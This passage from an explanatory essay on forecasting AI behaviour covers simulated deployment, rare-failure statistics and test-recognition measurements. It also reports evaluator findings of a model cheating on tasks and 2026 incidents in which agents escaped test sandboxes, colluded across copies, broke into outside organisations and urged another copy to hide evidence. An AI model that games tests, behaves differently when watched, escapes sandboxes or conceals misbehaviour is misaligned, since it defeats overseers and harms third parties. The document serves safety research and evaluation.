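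The formula does not show what new things the larger model can do. A rise from 14% to 16% could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a new ability to solve equations. Trends from smaller models can also mislead. In one test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Scores had been falling as models grew larger, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

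Some AI abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the way people score tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who counts only finished answers. Measuring single steps helps forecasters who know which steps a task requires, but nobody has a complete list for a task such as running a business.

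### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Developers also want to know how often a new model will misbehave. The usual safety tests contain prompts that people wrote or chose for their difficulty, so a model's failure rate on them may be very different from its rate in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method that OpenAI has tried. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, stripped of identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model and compares the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March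 2026.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a guess that nothing would change in only 11 of the 20 categories.

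The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, every predicted rate would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate. This part of the uncertainty is an engineering problem that OpenAI can work on.

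Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed. OpenAI tested using another model to imitate the responses of these tools. When that model had access to the original files and records, a third model did no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Outsiders lack OpenAI's private data, but a public collection of old conversations also gave usable forecasts. These were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the private data.

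### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet the model will fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. By the 3/t rule, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

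In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test. Most tests record only whether the model failed, but a prompt that produced a safe answer might produce a harmful one once in a million attempts. Researchers can often calculate that probability from the model without waiting for a harmful answer. The team then looked at how the probability rises among the most dangerous prompts.

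Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst 1 in 100 each have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, as the prompts became ten times rarer. If the exponent keeps halving at this rate, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance and the worst in 100,000 will have a 10⁻¹ chance, or one in ten, even though no prompt in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

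The full method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, calculate the probability p of the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues applied it to several of Anthropic's models, mostly with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the probability for the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the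 time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. But they never tested a forecast over more than a thousandfold range, and they assumed that prompts after release would be of the same kind as those in the test.

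The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on that range and on the sample, as a later test shows. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to messages from real users that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when the rarest and most dangerous prompts are of a different kind from the rest. If a sample contains none of them, its highest scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and no way of fitting the line to those scores can correct the forecast.

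Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model so that results on the test set better predicted results on the deployment set. Because a model can become more predictable by getting worse, they allowed only changes that lowered the risk scores. The average squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze-like world with rare traps. These were small artificial settings, and nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models.

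Researchers can also make rare failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This method needs far fewer samples to estimate the original rate, but researchers have to know which behaviour they are looking for. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods to prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing, and reports such behaviour in all 12 models it covers.

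OpenAI's simulated conversations can also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Tests that a model can recognise

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A language model could do something similar without anyone programming it to, because it may learn from its training data what a test looks like.

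Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The format alone was often enough to identify a test, for instance an exam-style question or a request to save the answer under a standard file name. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

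A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for places where it explicitly considered that it was being tested. They found this in 1.2% to 26.8% of the records from alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The graders also judged that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in the simulated conversations. This method works only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and later models' reasoning may reveal less.

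### One model, three measurements

A model's cheating can make even its ability hard to measure. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. METR expresses the result as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

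GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. The result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
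| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

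More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not show which row is right. If a model cheats on a task, evaluators cannot tell from that attempt whether it could have solved the task honestly. The usual rule counts every such attempt as a failure, so it may underestimate the model, while the last row credits the model with work it did not do. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by building tasks that are harder to cheat on. In the meantime, METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, which was a better guide than the direct measurement.

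METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was safer or just better at hiding its problems.

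### Lee's argument that certainty prevents learning

Edward Lee, who distinguished scientific from engineering models, argues that any intelligent system will be somewhat unpredictable. Such a system has to adapt to situations its designers did not foresee, so it must be able to learn, and Lee holds that a system cannot learn about something it is already certain of.

His simplest argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of A after someone has observed B:

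P(A|B) = P(B|A) P(A) / P(B)

P(A), called the prior, is the probability of A before the observation. Suppose a driverless car has just had a collision and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a person underneath it. A sensor then detects an unusual drag on the wheels, which happens 90% of the time if someone is there and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability rises to about 8%, and a second, independent signal of the same kind raises it to 89%. But if the engineers had assumed that nobody could fit under the car and set the prior to zero, the right-hand side would stay at zero after any number of signals, and the calculation would never lead the car to stop.

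Lee then suggests, more broadly, that prediction is the basis of intelligence, and that people developed logic and mathematics because these improved their predictions. He calls this claim radical. His main example is language models, which acquire some mathematical ability while learning to predict text. If he is right, proofs about algorithms may never explain what such systems do. He concludes that we can achieve certainty only by giving up intelligence.

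The argument from Bayes' rule is correct, but it is about a system's beliefs. A guarantee can instead apply to what the system is able to do, as when a separate circuit limits the factory robot's speed. If a similar circuit limits an insulin pump's hourly dose, the pump can keep revising its beliefs about how a patient responds to meals and exercise without invalidating the proof about the circuit.

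Such a limit prevents only some kinds of harm. A dose below the maximum can still be too much for a patient who has not eaten, and a lower maximum might give another patient too little. In these cases the designer depends on what the pump has learned, and Lee's doubts about certainty are justified.

A proof also does not require anyone to set a prior to zero. Since every proof about a machine has assumptions that might fail, the engineers in the example could have set the probability of a person being under the car at one in a million. Four signals of the same kind would then have raised it above 98%. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a system from being certain about its surroundings, but it does not show that an adaptive system must have no fixed limits.

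### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI systems got past limits that their developers had relied on. In July, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

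Random sampling and rounding do not explain these events, because the same break-ins would have happened on every run if the agents' output had been exactly repeatable. The undecidability of the halting problem does not explain them either, since nobody was relying on a general method for predicting programs.

Two other kinds of uncertainty did matter. The developers did not know how strongly their models would pursue a high score by forbidden means. There had been warnings. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR by June included attempts to get around restrictions and to make another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour. But knowing that a model sometimes breaks rules is not enough to predict where and when it will do so, or what hundreds of copies will do together.

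The developers were also wrong about the test environments, which gave the models more access to the outside world than anyone intended. This was a much more ordinary kind of ignorance, like a spacecraft designer's mistake about how two circuits are connected. Engineers can check what a test environment allows without predicting what a model will try, although a capable model may find a route they missed. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on network access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other tool-use work with its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.
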